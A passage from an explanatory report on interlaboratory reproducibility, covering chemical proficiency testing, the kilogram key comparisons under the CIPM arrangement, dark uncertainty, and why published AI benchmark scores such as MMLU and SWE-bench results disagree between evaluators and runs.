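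These minimums seem to reflect what is practical for organisers more than what a statistician would like. Many published estimates of reproducibility come from about ten laboratories, so one method's figure can be 50% larger than another's without much evidence that the method is worse.

### The Horwitz curve

Although single studies are imprecise, thousands of them together can reveal a pattern. Horwitz compared collaborative studies of food analysis and found that the relative spread between laboratories depended mainly on how much of the substance the sample contained. According to the Royal Society of Chemistry's *The amazing Horwitz function* (2004), the analyte, the material and the physical principle of the method made remarkably little difference. The rule, which Horwitz and colleagues published in 1980, is

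σ = 0.02 × c^0.8495

where σ is the predicted reproducibility standard deviation and c is the concentration, both as fractions of the sample's mass. For one part per million, c is 0.000001 and σ comes to 0.00000016, so laboratories should differ with a standard deviation of about 16 per cent of the value. For a pure substance the figure is 2 per cent, and it doubles each time the concentration falls a hundredfold.

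Collaborative studies from the 1920s fell on the same curve as those from the 1990s, despite much better instruments. Nobody has derived the curve's exponent from basic principles. One suggestion is that chemists stop refining a method once it is good enough for its users, so the curve reflects what people need as well as what instruments can do. That would fit the lack of progress over 70 years, but it does not explain why the needs of so many users follow one formula.

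Horwitz's formula predicts too much disagreement at both ends of the concentration scale. Thompson (2000), in *Recent trends in inter-laboratory precision at ppb and sub-ppb concentrations*, examined nine studies of mycotoxins, which are poisons made by moulds, covering 47 test materials. Below about 120 parts per billion, the relative standard deviation stayed near 22 per cent however low the concentration. At one part per billion, the formula predicts 45 per cent. With that much disagreement, laboratories would have trouble telling whether the poison was there at all, and the method would be of little use. For concentrations above 13.8 per cent, Thompson replaced the formula with σ = 0.01 × c^0.5, which predicts closer agreement than Horwitz's.

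The correction matters when an organiser uses the curve to grade laboratories. In one proficiency test for aflatoxin in milk, all but one of the plotted results were satisfactory under the original formula, compared with about 81 per cent under the corrected one.

Chemists also divide a method's observed s_R by the predicted value to get the Horwitz ratio, or HorRat. IUPAC's *Horwitz ratio* gives the acceptable range in practice as 0.5 to 2.0. The invented copper results have a ratio of about 0.57. *Predicted Standard Deviation* (2021), on tests of animal feed, notes that the ratio is a suitable criterion only if concentration alone explains the spread. European food law based some of its precision requirements for mycotoxin methods on the Horwitz curve. EURL-MP (2024), guidance from the European Union's reference laboratory for these toxins, says a review in 2018 and 2019 prompted the revised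 requirements of 2023.

Laboratories in a proficiency test can usually choose their own methods, and this freedom appears to add almost nothing, on average, to their disagreement. Thompson's *The comparison between reproducibility standard deviations from collaborative trials and proficiency tests* covers 907 food tests that FAPAS, a British proficiency testing scheme, ran in 2014, each with at least 27 laboratories. Over the main range of the Horwitz curve, the median ratio of observed to predicted spread was 1.01.

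The individual ratios varied widely, with a standard deviation of 0.53, and Thompson did not compare the two kinds of study on the same foods. Collaborative studies may also have an unusually large spread because, as Eurachem notes, the procedure is often new to the participants. When laboratories use their own methods, their skill with those methods might offset the variation caused by using different ones. The comparison still gives some reason to doubt that a shared written procedure is enough to make laboratories' results agree.

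### Finding a right answer

An organiser can estimate s_r and s_R without knowing the true value, but scoring a laboratory in a proficiency test also requires an assigned value. *The International Harmonized Protocol for the proficiency testing of analytical chemistry laboratories* (Thompson, Ellison and Wood, 2006) compares the ways of setting one.

With formulation, the organiser adds a known amount of the analyte to a material that contains none and calculates the concentration. This works well for liquids. In a solid, the added analyte may be less tightly bound than in a natural sample, so laboratories can extract it more easily than they would in their normal work.

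A reference laboratory can instead measure the material by a method with a small uncertainty. The resulting value is independent of the participants, but proving that the method works on that material may be expensive. An organiser can also send out a certified reference material, though participants may recognise it and look up its value. Several expert laboratories can check each other's results, at about the cost of certifying a reference material. If they use only routine procedures, their results tend to be no better than other laboratories'.

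Most organisers use the participants' consensus as the target value because it costs nothing extra. They prefer the median or a robust mean, since one extreme result can shift an ordinary mean. If five laboratories report 9.8, 9.9, 10.0, 10.1 and 15.0, the mean is 10.96, although four of the five results are close to 10. A common form of robust mean starts from the median. The organiser replaces any result more than 1.5 robust standard deviations from the centre with the value at that limit, then takes the mean. Repeating this until the mean stops changing gives about 10.1.

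A consensus from few laboratories is uncertain. Thompson and colleagues estimate its standard uncertainty by dividing the robust standard deviation of the results by the square root of the number of laboratories. They advise against issuing ordinary scores when the square of this uncertainty exceeds a tenth of σ_p², where σ_p is the standard deviation that the organiser considers acceptable. Under their protocol, organisers can use a robust mean without further checks if the results look roughly symmetric and their spread is no more than about 1.2 × σ_p. With a spread of 1.2 × σ_p, organisers need at least 15 laboratories to keep the uncertainty low enough for ordinary scores. Thompson and colleagues also consider a consensus undesirably uncertain when it comes from fewer than about 15 laboratories.

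The organiser should also check that the samples are alike, usually by taking at least ten packaged units at random and measuring each twice. If the standard deviation between units is less than 0.3 × σ_p, differences between units will widen the spread of scores by less than 5 per cent.

### z, zeta and En scores

The commonest score in analytical chemistry is

z = (x − x_a) ÷ σ_p

where x is the laboratory's result and x_a the assigned value. A score between −2 and 2 is satisfactory. One beyond −3 or 3 calls for investigation and correction, and scores in between are questionable. A laboratory with no bias and a standard deviation equal to σ_p will fall outside ±2 about once in 20 tests, so a single questionable score means little.

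Thompson and colleagues want organisers to set σ_p according to how accurate a result needs to be for its users, and to announce it beforehand. A relative uncertainty of 10 per cent is probably adequate for many environmental measurements, but far too large for pricing a shipment of scrap that contains gold. Some organisers instead use the spread of the participants' results. About 95 per cent of laboratories then get satisfactory scores in every round, whether or not any of them is accurate enough.

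A z score ignores the uncertainty that a laboratory claims for its result. The zeta score takes it into account:

ζ = (x − x_a) ÷ √(u(x)² + u(x_a)²)

Here u(x) is the standard uncertainty of the laboratory's result and u(x_a) is that of the assigned value. The usual cut-offs are again 2 and 3. Suppose the assigned value for the copper sample is 10.0 with a standard uncertainty of 0.1, and σ_p is 0.5. Laboratory C reported 11.0, so its z score is 2.0, just within the satisfactory range. If it reported a standard uncertainty of 0.09, based only on its repeat measurements, its zeta score is 7.4. This means its stated uncertainty is much too small, though its result may be good enough for the customer.

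Calibration laboratories commonly use the En score, which replaces standard uncertainties with expanded ones:

En = (x − x_a) ÷ √(U(x)² + U(x_a)²)

An expanded uncertainty, U, is usually twice the standard uncertainty and covers about 95 per cent of the likely values. The result is satisfactory if En is between −1 and 1. Laboratory C's En would be 3.7, half its zeta score.

A laboratory can lower its zeta and En scores, but not its z score, by claiming a very large uncertainty, even if its result is then too vague to use. Thompson and colleagues advise organisers of routine chemical tests to issue only z scores and let participants calculate zeta themselves. They also oppose league tables, because a laboratory's rank varies from round to round much more than its score does, and the laboratory with the smallest score in a round is unlikely to be the best.

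### When most laboratories share an error

A consensus can be wrong when many participants share a bias. Suppose a food contains 10 milligrams per kilogram of a contaminant and 20 laboratories measure it. Fifteen use an extraction step that recovers only 80 per cent, and report about 8. The other five extract everything and report about 10. The median will be close to 8. With a σ_p of 0.5, the five correct laboratories will have z scores of about 4.

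A robust mean helps little here because it gives less weight to results far from the majority, and in this case those results are the correct ones. Peer groups in hospital testing had the same weakness.

Thompson and colleagues report that, in long experience, consensus values have usually been very close to reliable reference values. They consider an undetected bias shared by the whole group rare, except in small groups that use the same method. A more common problem is that laboratories split into distinct groups with different answers, which a graph of the results can often reveal. If the graph has two clear peaks, the organiser may choose one, but only with independent evidence that it is correct, such as details of the methods. Otherwise, under the protocol, the organiser should abandon the consensus and issue no scores for that round.

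Youden thought laboratories in a collaborative study should be judged against the consensus, even when the true composition was known. If most of them had followed the procedure faithfully and got the wrong answer, the procedure was at fault. In that case, a laboratory that got the right answer might have departed from the instructions in a useful way, which it should explain, or made an error that happened to cancel the method's bias.

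### When the procedure defines the quantity

The amount of copper in a feed sample doesn't depend on the chemist's method, so if two methods give clearly different values for the total, at least one is wrong. Dietary fibre is harder to define because it is a mixture of plant substances that human digestion leaves largely intact, not a single molecule. In a common type of procedure, the laboratory treats the food with enzymes that imitate digestion, weighs what remains, and subtracts the leftover protein and minerals. In an older procedure, the laboratory boils the food in acid and then in alkali, which dissolves some of the material that the enzymes would leave behind. This gives a lower figure, known as crude fibre, which can still be a correct measurement of crude fibre.

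Metrologists call fibre a method-defined measurand because the procedure is part of the definition of the quantity. A laboratory's result can still be wrong, but only in relation to a particular procedure. If the laboratory's enzymes have weakened, for example, some starch will survive and the laboratory will report too much fibre.

Suppose four laboratories measure the fibre in the same bread. Two use one procedure and report 9.9 and 10.1 grams per 100 grams. Two use another and report 12.9 and 13.1. The ISO model's formula would give a between-laboratory standard deviation of about 1.7, although laboratories using the same procedure differ by only 0.2. The median is 11.5, which is wrong under either procedure, and scoring against it would penalise all four laboratories.

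For such quantities, Thompson and colleagues say that the assigned value should normally come from one clearly defined procedure, and that participants must know in advance which one. An organiser may combine results from several procedures only if there is evidence that they are effectively equivalent. It can set a separate assigned value for each procedure if there is a clear need. To find out how much of a disagreement comes from the procedures rather than the laboratories, the organiser can ask every laboratory to apply both procedures to the same bread.

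## National measurement institutes and the 1999 mutual recognition arrangement

When chemical laboratories disagree, the organiser of a proficiency test can often ask a better-equipped laboratory for the right answer. National measurement institutes seldom have that option, because each keeps its country's best standards of mass, length, voltage and other quantities. Two institutes that disagree can only compare their standards with each other's and with those of other countries.

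Disagreements between national institutes matter for trade. A local laboratory calibrates a factory's scales with weights that have been checked against the national institute's. If the factory exports, a foreign regulator may ask why it should trust that institute. BIPM (2015), a review by the International Bureau of Weights and Measures, explains that regulators wanted measurements to trace back to their own national institute, which became a problem as trade spread around the world. A resolution of the General Conference on Weights and Measures, CGPM (1999), noted that countries were negotiating more and more separate agreements about one another's calibration and testing services.

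To replace this patchwork, the International Committee for Weights and Measures (CIPM) drew up a single arrangement, *Mutual recognition of national measurement standards and of calibration and measurement certificates* (2003). Institutes from 38 countries signed it in Paris in October 1999, along with two international organisations. They agreed to establish how closely their standards match and to recognise one another's certificates. NSAI's *The essential points of the BIPM Mutual Recognition Arrangement (MRA)*, a summary from Ireland's standards authority, adds that governments could then base wider trade agreements on the results.

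### How the parts of the arrangement fit together

The evidence comes from key comparisons. In each field, a Consultative Committee of international experts chooses a set of comparisons that test the main techniques. Normally only the most experienced institutes take part. Each comparison produces a reference value, and a participant's degree of equivalence is its deviation from that value together with the uncertainty of the deviation.

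Regional organisations of institutes then run comparisons for their other members. BIPM's *Measurement comparisons in the CIPM MRA* (2021), the current rulebook, recommends that at least two participants from the worldwide comparison also join the regional one, to link the two. The regional results never change the worldwide reference value. If institute L was 3 units above that value in the worldwide comparison, and institute M is 5 units above L in the regional one, then M is 8 units above the reference value, with some added uncertainty from the link.

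Each institute also publishes claims about its services, called calibration and measurement capabilities, so that customers know what it can measure for them. A claim specifies a quantity, a range and an uncertainty. Other institutes review it before BIPM lists it in a public database, and BIPM (2022), guidance for length measurements, says that published claims must be consistent with comparison results. Institutes can't run a comparison for every claim, so the protocol must specify which claims a comparison can support, which the rulebook calls "how far the light shines". For example, a good result at 1 kilogram is decent evidence about measurements at 500 grams but much weaker evidence about measurements at 1 milligram.

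Participants also know that others will check their results, as hospital staff do when they recognise a proficiency sample, so the results may not reflect everyday work. To cover that work, each institute needs a quality system of written procedures, records and internal checks, which its regional organisation approves. A claim without a comparison is supported only by the institute's own assurance, but even a good comparison result is weak evidence about a certificate issued two years later unless something keeps the institute's work consistent in between.

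In January 2021, BIPM's *Revised CIPM MRA documents* (2021) counted 258 institutes in the arrangement. The signatories came from 62 member states, 40 associates and four international organisations, and they had designated 152 further institutes. An earlier review, CIPM's *Recommendations from the Working Group on the Implementation and Operation* (2016), reported almost 1,400 comparisons and more than 24,000 claims. That is about 17 claims per comparison, so the claims depend heavily on how broadly reviewers are willing to apply each result.

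### One comparison from protocol to publication

Until 20 May 2019, the kilogram was defined as the mass of a platinum-iridium cylinder that BIPM kept near Paris. It is now defined by a fixed value of the Planck constant, a number from quantum physics, so any institute with the right equipment can in principle make its own kilogram. Most use a Kibble balance, which weighs an object against an electromagnetic force. Others calculate the mass of a sphere of very pure silicon from its volume, the spacing of its atoms and the mass of its surface layers. Both methods are accurate to a few tens of micrograms (µg, millionths of a gram) per kilogram.

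BIPM organised the first key comparison of these new kilograms, with seven participants. The technical protocol is dated 21 October 2019 (Stock, 2021, *First CCM key comparison of kg realizations*). The organiser, known as the pilot institute, writes this protocol, which describes the objects to measure, the form for reporting results, the main sources of uncertainty and the method for calculating the reference value. It does not prescribe how participants produce their own standards, because the purpose is to compare those standards as they are. In a comparison of AI evaluators, the equivalent would be to let each evaluator build its own scaffold.

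In many comparisons, a single travelling standard goes from one institute to the next. For the kilogram, each institute instead determined the mass of one or two of its own standards and sent them to BIPM, which compared them all in a vacuum between November 2019 and February 2020. A standard that gains or loses mass on the way will create a false disagreement, so participants weigh each standard again after it returns. Pandemic travel restrictions prevented this check for three of the seven participants.

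The third comparison, in 2024 and 2025, had better data on stability. *Key comparison of kilogram realizations* (Stock, Conceição and colleagues, 2026) reports that 15 of 18 standards changed by no more than 10 µg between the two checks. Nobody knew when in the journey the changes happened, so BIPM applied half of each as a correction and increased the uncertainty. A steel cylinder from the institute in Chinese Taipei lost 14.6 µg, so BIPM lowered its value by 7.3 µg. The uncertainty of that correction was 4.9 µg, which was small compared with the institute's uncertainty of 37 µg.

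Each participant must submit an uncertainty budget with its result, listing every known source of error and its estimated size. The pilot excludes any result submitted without one. Participants commit to their uncertainties before they see the other results, so they cannot enlarge them afterwards to cover a difference. If a result looks odd, the pilot asks the institute to check for numerical errors without revealing the size or direction of the discrepancy. If the institute finds no error, the result stands.

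The last kilogram results arrived on 29 May 2020. On 20 July, BIPM sent the first version of Draft A, which names the participants and proposes a reference value. Draft A is confidential to the participants, who must all agree on it before it becomes Draft B and goes to the Consultative Committee. It went to the Committee on 12 October, and the public final report followed four days later. The process took a year, including about four months of pandemic delay.

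Once Draft A is out, a participant may correct reporting errors, such as a typing error or a wrong unit prefix. It may not withdraw a result because the result differs from the reference value or is inconsistent with the institute's published claims. Values and uncertainties can be changed or removed only if all participants agree and either the travelling standard clearly failed or something else invalidated the comparison. An institute that thinks its result is unrepresentative can ask for a new comparison with the pilot or another participant, but the old result remains on record.

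Applying these rules can require judgement. In the third kilogram comparison, China's institute, NIM, sent two standards whose results differed by 195 µg, far more than its uncertainty budget could explain. NIM rechecked its data and found nothing wrong. The report suggests that one of the standards may have lost mass before its first stability check, and NIM agreed to withdraw it. The main evidence that the standard had failed was therefore the discrepancy itself. Withdrawing it left NIM's result further from the reference value, at about 21 µg below. Under the report's averaging formula, keeping both standards would have put the combined result within about 5 µg of it.

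### Reference values and degrees of equivalence

The usual calculations come from Cox (2002), in *The evaluation of key comparison data*. Bich, Cox and colleagues (2002), in *Proposed guidelines for the evaluation of key comparison data*, set out the same two procedures in a draft that year. The first procedure applies when participants measure independently and their errors are normally distributed. If institute i reports x_i with standard uncertainty u_i, the reference value is a weighted mean:

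x_ref = Σ(x_i ÷ u_i²) ÷ Σ(1 ÷ u_i²)

An institute that claims half the uncertainty of another gets four times the weight. The standard uncertainty of the reference value is

u(x_ref) = 1 ÷ √(Σ(1 ÷ u_i²))

The analyst then checks whether the results scatter more than their uncertainties allow:

χ² = Σ((x_i − x_ref)² ÷ u_i²)

If the n participants have stated their uncertainties correctly, this chi-squared value should be about n − 1. The test fails if chance would produce a larger value less than 5 per cent of the time. If the results pass, the degree of equivalence of institute i is the pair

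d_i = x_i − x_ref and U(d_i) = 2 × √(u_i² − u(x_ref)²)

The minus sign under the square root arises because each institute's result is part of the reference value, which makes the two positively correlated. The covariance between x_i and x_ref is exactly u(x_ref)², so the variance of their difference is u_i² + u(x_ref)² − 2u(x_ref)², or u_i² − u(x_ref)². When two institutes are compared directly, the difference is x_i − x_j and the variances add as usual.

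If the test fails and the participants cannot correct or withdraw the discrepant results, the second procedure uses the median. A computer draws a random value for each institute from a normal distribution with mean x_i and standard deviation u_i, takes the median, and repeats this about a million times. The average of the medians is the reference value and their standard deviation is its uncertainty. Bich and colleagues expected the median to do better when up to about a third of the results are discrepant. A second paper titled *The evaluation of key comparison data* (Cox, 2007) developed another option, finding the largest subset of results that are consistent with one another.

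The kilogram comparisons show how the first procedure works in practice. *Report on the Calculation of the CCM Consensus Value for the Kilogram* (Stock and Davidson, 2026) gives the results below as differences, in micrograms, from the mass scale that BIPM maintains with its platinum-iridium working standards. Each ± figure is one standard uncertainty.

| Institute | 2019 | 2021 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
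| BIPM | 6.4 ± 49.1 | −39.1 ± 41.2 | −17.8 ± 36.1 |
| CMS/ITRI, Chinese Taipei | | | 4.0 ± 37.1 |
| KRISS, South Korea | 53.6 ± 107.2 | | |
| LNE, France | | 47.7 ± 108.1 | −0.8 ± 36.8 |
| METAS, Switzerland | | −41.5 ± 48.1 | −51.1 ± 54.1 |
| NIM, China | −30.5 ± 45.6 | 2.0 ± 40.6 | −32.2 ± 29.3 |
| NIST, United States | −18.5 ± 27.0 | −15.8 ± 26.6 | −15.0 ± 13.5 |
| NMIJ, Japan | −16.6 ± 21.4 | −8.6 ± 23.4 | −21.5 ± 21.0 |
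| NRC, Canada | −3.4 ± 11.8 | 3.8 ± 11.2 | 9.5 ± 11.8 |
| PTB, Germany | −39.9 ± 12.8 | −46.3 ± 14.2 | −18.5 ± 13.7 |
| UME, Türkiye | | −15.2 ± 58.5 | −35.9 ± 36.7 |
| Reference value | −18.8 ± 7.5 | −15.2 ± 7.4 | −10.7 ± 6.4 |

All three sets passed the chi-squared test. In 2021 the value was 8.9, below the limit of 15.5. Yet the two institutes with the smallest uncertainties, Canada's and Germany's, differed by 50 µg, nearly three times the uncertainty of that difference. Both also differed from the reference value by more than their expanded uncertainties. These two results account for about 7.7 of the 8.9. The other seven contributed only 1.2, when about 7 would be typical. Their stated uncertainties were probably too large, which helped the whole set pass.

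The same two institutes had 71 per cent of the weight in the 2021 reference value, and BIPM's report on that comparison calls this problematic. Filliben, of NIST, had argued strongly against the weighted mean when a committee discussed the guidelines in 2002, according to minutes published by BIPM. In 2021 the median of the results was the same as the weighted mean, −15.2 µg, but in 2024 the median of the nine results behind the reference value was −18.5 µg, while the weighted mean was −10.7 µg.

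### Dark uncertainty

Metrologists call the spread that no participant's budget accounts for "dark uncertainty". *Bayesian model selection* (2021), a paper on adjusting physical constants, cites a 2011 article by Thompson and Ellison for the term. A random-effects model estimates its size with a version of the ISO model for chemical laboratories:

x_i = μ + λ_i + ε_i

Here μ is the general mean and λ_i is the laboratory effect, whose standard deviation, τ, is the dark uncertainty. The term ε_i replaces the repeat error and covers everything in the institute's uncertainty budget. Its standard deviation is u_i, as reported by the institute.

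In a method that goes back to Mandel and Paule in 1970, the analyst increases τ from zero until

Σ((x_i − μ)² ÷ (u_i² + τ²)) = n − 1

recalculating μ each time as a weighted mean with weights 1 ÷ (u_i² + τ²). As τ grows, the weights become more equal, so an institute with a very small stated uncertainty has less influence. If the sum is already below n − 1 when τ is zero, the estimate is zero and the model gives the ordinary weighted mean.

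For the 2021 kilogram results, this method gives a τ of about 5 µg. Applied to Canada and Germany alone, it gives about 33 µg. Two institutes are far too few for a reliable estimate, and a pair that disagrees is easy to find in any large set. But these two had also disagreed by 41 µg in the 2017 data and by about 36 µg in 2019, in the same direction each time. The estimate from all the participants is zero for both 2019 and 2024. An overall estimate can therefore fail to show a persistent disagreement between the institutes that matter most to the reference value.

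An older remedy, the Birge ratio, multiplies every participant's uncertainty by the same factor until the results are consistent. It leaves the relative weights unchanged, so the institutes that report the smallest uncertainties keep their influence. In the numerical study in *Bayesian model selection*, the random-effects model performed better than the Birge ratio when its own assumptions were wrong.

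Dark uncertainty can be much larger than anything in the kilogram data. For Newton's gravitational constant, *Shades of Dark Uncertainty and Consensus Value for the Newtonian Constant* (2019) reports an estimated dark uncertainty of 0.00127 in a value of 6.67408 (both times 10⁻¹¹ in SI units), about four times the uncertainty of the consensus value.

*Titanic overconfidence* (2026), a paper on measuring semiconductors, points out that these estimates are lower bounds, because an error that all participants share does not make their results differ. Some kilogram results share inputs. Chinese Taipei's institute measured only the surface layers of its silicon sphere and relied on PTB, the German institute, for the core's volume and atomic spacing. If PTB's values were wrong, both institutes' results could contain the same error.

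PTB eventually found part of the cause of its disagreement with Canada. Its software for analysing X-ray spectra had overestimated the background and so underestimated the oxygen on the surface of the silicon spheres. The correction added about 15 µg to the mass of a sphere, and Stock and colleagues report that the same fault had affected PTB's results in 2019 and 2021. In 2024 the gap between Germany and Canada fell to 28 µg, with an uncertainty of 18 µg. After a detailed investigation, NIST reduced a component of its uncertainty budget called dark uncertainty from 24.3 to 8.8 parts per billion, which roughly halved its total uncertainty.

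### A kilogram by agreement

The new definition of the kilogram allowed every institute to issue certificates based on its own realization of the unit. In 2017, however, the eight measurements available for fixing the Planck constant were inconsistent, differing by up to four standard uncertainties. If each institute had used its own realization, the same weight could have been assigned different masses in Ottawa and Berlin. The Consultative Committee for Mass asked all the institutes to use a consensus value until the spread of results matched the stated uncertainties.

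This value is an offset from BIPM's mass scale, which still represents the old platinum-iridium cylinder. It has been −2 µg since February 2021, −7 µg since March 2023 and −12 µg since 1 March 2026, as BIPM's *Third Consensus Value of the Kilogram to be Implemented* (2025) announced. An object measured as 1 kilogram on BIPM's scale is therefore now taken to be 12 µg lighter than 1 kilogram. The committee set the uncertainty at 20 µg, which is typical of a mature experiment. The statistical uncertainty of the average is only 4.7 µg, but the larger figure gives some protection against errors that the calculation does not capture.

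The 2026 value started as the plain average of the three reference values, −14.9 µg, which was 7.9 µg from the previous value. The committee's rules allow it to limit changes to 5 µg, so that an improvement in one experiment or a change of participants does not shift every country's mass scale too abruptly. After a review, it chose −12 µg.

The average also includes PTB's uncorrected results from 2019 and 2021. Adding 15 µg to each result would raise the reference values for those years by about 5 and 4 µg, given PTB's weight in them, and bring the average of all three reference values to about −11.8 µg. The limit on changes happened to bring the official value very close to this corrected average.

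The consensus value remains in force for now, but BIPM's *Guide to the Consensus Value of the kilogram* (2025) says institutes may eventually use their own experiments directly. One condition is that at least five experiments produce consistent results in two consecutive comparisons. Stock and colleagues found that every experiment that took part repeatedly since 2019 agreed with its own earlier results within the uncertainties. But Canada's 2024 result was 20.2 µg above the reference value, with an expanded uncertainty of 19.8 µg. Among ten participants, a marginal result like this would occur by chance about 40 per cent of the time.

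### Costs, criticisms and reforms

The system is slow and takes a lot of work. For the third kilogram comparison, BIPM measured 468 mass differences over about six weeks, and some participants had spent months on their own measurements beforehand. Under the rules, results are normally due in time for the Consultative Committee's next meeting, about three years later. The pilot usually pays for the organisation and the travelling standard, and participants pay for their own measurements.

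Published claims can also be out of date. An archived NIST page, *CIPM Mutual Recognition Arrangement*, told customers that some NIST services might be more accurate than the database indicated, because new claims took time to appear. The opposite error is more worrying, since a customer may rely on a claim that the institute can no longer support. If a comparison contradicts a published claim, the institute's regional organisation has 90 days to present a plan to correct the problem. If the plan has not worked within six months of the discovery, the regional organisation must ask for the claim to be greyed out in the database until the institute shows it can support the claim again. This gives customers some protection, but a doubtful claim can stay listed for six months, and the organisation responsible for starting the process is made up of the institute's neighbours.

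After the 2016 review, BIPM rewrote the supporting documents and published the new versions in January 2021. A single rulebook for comparisons replaced two older documents. Under it, an institute trying a new measurement can join in "pilot study" mode without having its name published, though the result will not normally support a claim. The committee for mass decided in 2023 to compare kilograms every three years instead of every two. In the first kilogram comparison, some reports took up to six months to arrive. Stock then recommended a two-month deadline and proposed keeping the travelling standards at BIPM until the reports came in, so that someone could check them if there was a discrepancy.

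The statistical criticisms have led to less change. Possolo (2021), in *CIPM MRA-G-11 v1.2*, presents the proposals of an international task group that he led. The group wanted analysts to account for dark uncertainty when it is significant, and to exclude results for scientific reasons, using statistical tests only as a warning. It also suggested calculating each institute's deviation from a reference value that leaves out that institute's result. For Canada in 2024, this would increase the deviation from 20 to 29 µg and its expanded uncertainty from 20 to 28 µg. The verdict would be the same, but readers could see how far Canada's result had shifted the reference value.

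The group's most debatable proposal was to choose the statistical method after seeing the data. A method fixed in advance may suit the results badly, as the weighted mean arguably did in 2021, but participants who see the results will also see which method favours them. The group therefore proposed agreeing beforehand on how to choose the method, which at least two committees had already decided to do. The final report on the third kilogram comparison, dated December 2025, still cites version 1.1 of the rulebook, which the group had wanted to replace.

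## Published AI scores that disagree, 2023 to 2026

For years, developers, universities and independent groups have published scores for the same AI models on the same tests, which amounts to an informal interlaboratory comparison. It is much weaker evidence than a key comparison because no pilot institute chose the participants, fixed the conditions or collected uncertainty budgets. But it covers thousands of models, and some of the disagreements between scores have known causes.

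### One model, two scores

In 2023 Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models, ran a public ranking called the Open LLM Leaderboard. One of its four tests was MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a set of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects. LLaMA 65B, an open model from Meta, scored 48.8 per cent with the leaderboard's software, about 15 points below the score in Meta's paper. In an online discussion titled *Why MMLU is so much lower than the results reported*, one user complained that Meta's paper mentioned custom prompts without disclosing them.

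Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* describes an investigation in which the company ran three programs on the same models: the original code from the Berkeley team that wrote MMLU, Stanford University's HELM, and the non-profit EleutherAI's Evaluation Harness, which the leaderboard used.

One of the questions was "How did the 2008 financial crisis affect America's international reputation?" The correct answer, A, is that it damaged support for the American economic model. Answer D, the shortest of the four, is that it reduced global use of the dollar. The three prompts were nearly the same, and all put five worked examples before the question. The Harness left out an opening line that gave the subject and added the word "Choices" before the answers, and the Berkeley program left out the word "Question".

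The programs differed more in how they decided what the model had answered. A language model gives a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Suppose, with invented figures, that it gives these:

| Next token | Probability | Probability of the answer's text after that letter | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.0025 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.0020 |
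| C | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.0015 |
| D | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.0040 |
| An irrelevant word | 0.30 | | |

The Berkeley program compared only the four letters, so it would choose A and mark the model right. HELM took the most likely token overall, so it would pick the irrelevant word and mark the model wrong. The Harness compared the probabilities of the complete answers, letter and text together. It would choose D, partly because a short answer has fewer word probabilities to multiply together, and would also mark the model wrong. A program can correct for length, but its developers have to decide whether it should.

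Hugging Face reports scores for eight models, including these six:

| Model | Berkeley | HELM | Harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 65B | 63.6 | 63.7 | 48.8 |
| LLaMA 30B | 58.4 | 58.3 | 45.7 |
| Falcon 40B | 55.8 | 57.1 | 52.7 |
| LLaMA 7B | 35.1 | 33.9 | 34.2 |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 26.2 | 25.6 | 33.3 |
| Falcon 7B | 25.4 | 27.8 | 35.0 |

The Harness ranked Falcon 40B above LLaMA 65B, and the other two programs ranked it below. No simple correction would make the Harness scores match the others, because they were 15 points lower for the strongest model and about 7 points higher for the weakest models, which the other programs scored close to the 25 per cent expected from guessing. As with dietary fibre, the procedure partly defined the quantity being measured. Hugging Face did not think any of the three programs was clearly best, since restricting a model to the four answer letters may help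 weak models too much.

The Harness may also have had a bug. A user in another discussion, *Issue with LLAMA MMLU results*, reported that the leaderboard's version split text into tokens incorrectly, which lowered LLaMA models' scores by about 5 points on average. Volunteers later changed the Harness to match the Berkeley program. Even so, Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) described published MMLU scores as hard to compare, and introduced a ranking that used standard prompts and included all the raw answers.

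### Variation that repeats reveal

AI agents, which use tools over many steps, can get noticeably different scores when an identical test run is repeated. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 attempts at tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 faults in real software for a model to fix. They used three models and two scaffolds. A system's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on the run, and the standard deviation was above 1.5 points even at temperature zero. They note that most papers report a single run.

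An evaluator who wants an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference between two systems, at the usual 5 per cent significance level, needs roughly

15.7 × (s ÷ d)²

runs of each, where s is the standard deviation between runs and d is the difference. With s at 1.5 points, this gives 9 runs for a difference of 2 points and 36 for a difference of 1 point. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites the same two figures from a power analysis of repeated SWE-bench runs. Many published improvements are of about this size, so a single run of each system is poor evidence for them.

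*WatchPoint* (2026), a study of agents that build websites, contains an accidental repeat test at temperature zero, because two of its configurations were identical until the first attempt at a task had failed. The two sets of first attempts gave different pass or fail results on 113 of 980 tasks (11.5 per cent), and on 104 of 820 (12.7 per cent) with another model. If each change was equally likely to go either way, most would cancel out and the overall score would typically move by only about one point. Changes cancel out less within a single project of around 20 tasks, and one project's score fell from 60 to 25 per cent.

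Blackwell, Barry and Cohn (2024), in *Towards Reproducible LLM Evaluation*, found no combination of settings that made all six of their models give the same answers every time. Only one model always did so with a fixed random seed, and it ran on a local computer rather than on shared cloud machines. For their simple questions about compass directions, three repeats at temperature zero were usually enough to predict the next average score to within half a point. Question-and-answer tests seem to need far fewer repeats than agent tests, although this study used older models.

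Much of the variation comes from tasks at the edge of a model's ability. In *AgentLens* (2026), one coding agent's scores over five runs had a standard deviation of 0.94 on a 100-point index. Of 32 combinations of task and simulated user, 15 passed a formal check every time, one failed every time, and 16 passed in some runs and failed in others. Passing or failing this check accounted for 60.5 per cent of the variance in the index, so inconsistency in the model judge's scores accounted for less.

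When task outcomes vary between runs, the rule for combining attempts has a large effect on the score. *ORAgentBench* (2026) reports three identical runs on 107 planning and optimisation tasks. The agent solved 47 tasks (44 per cent) at least once, but only 14 (13 per cent) in all three runs. Two evaluators could therefore publish different scores from the same data.

### Variation that only a second evaluator reveals

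Repeating an evaluation doesn't change the evaluator's choices, so a hundred runs of the Harness would still have given LLaMA 65B a score of about 48.8. An evaluator can vary a choice on purpose, but only if someone thinks to do it, whereas a second evaluator will often have chosen differently already.

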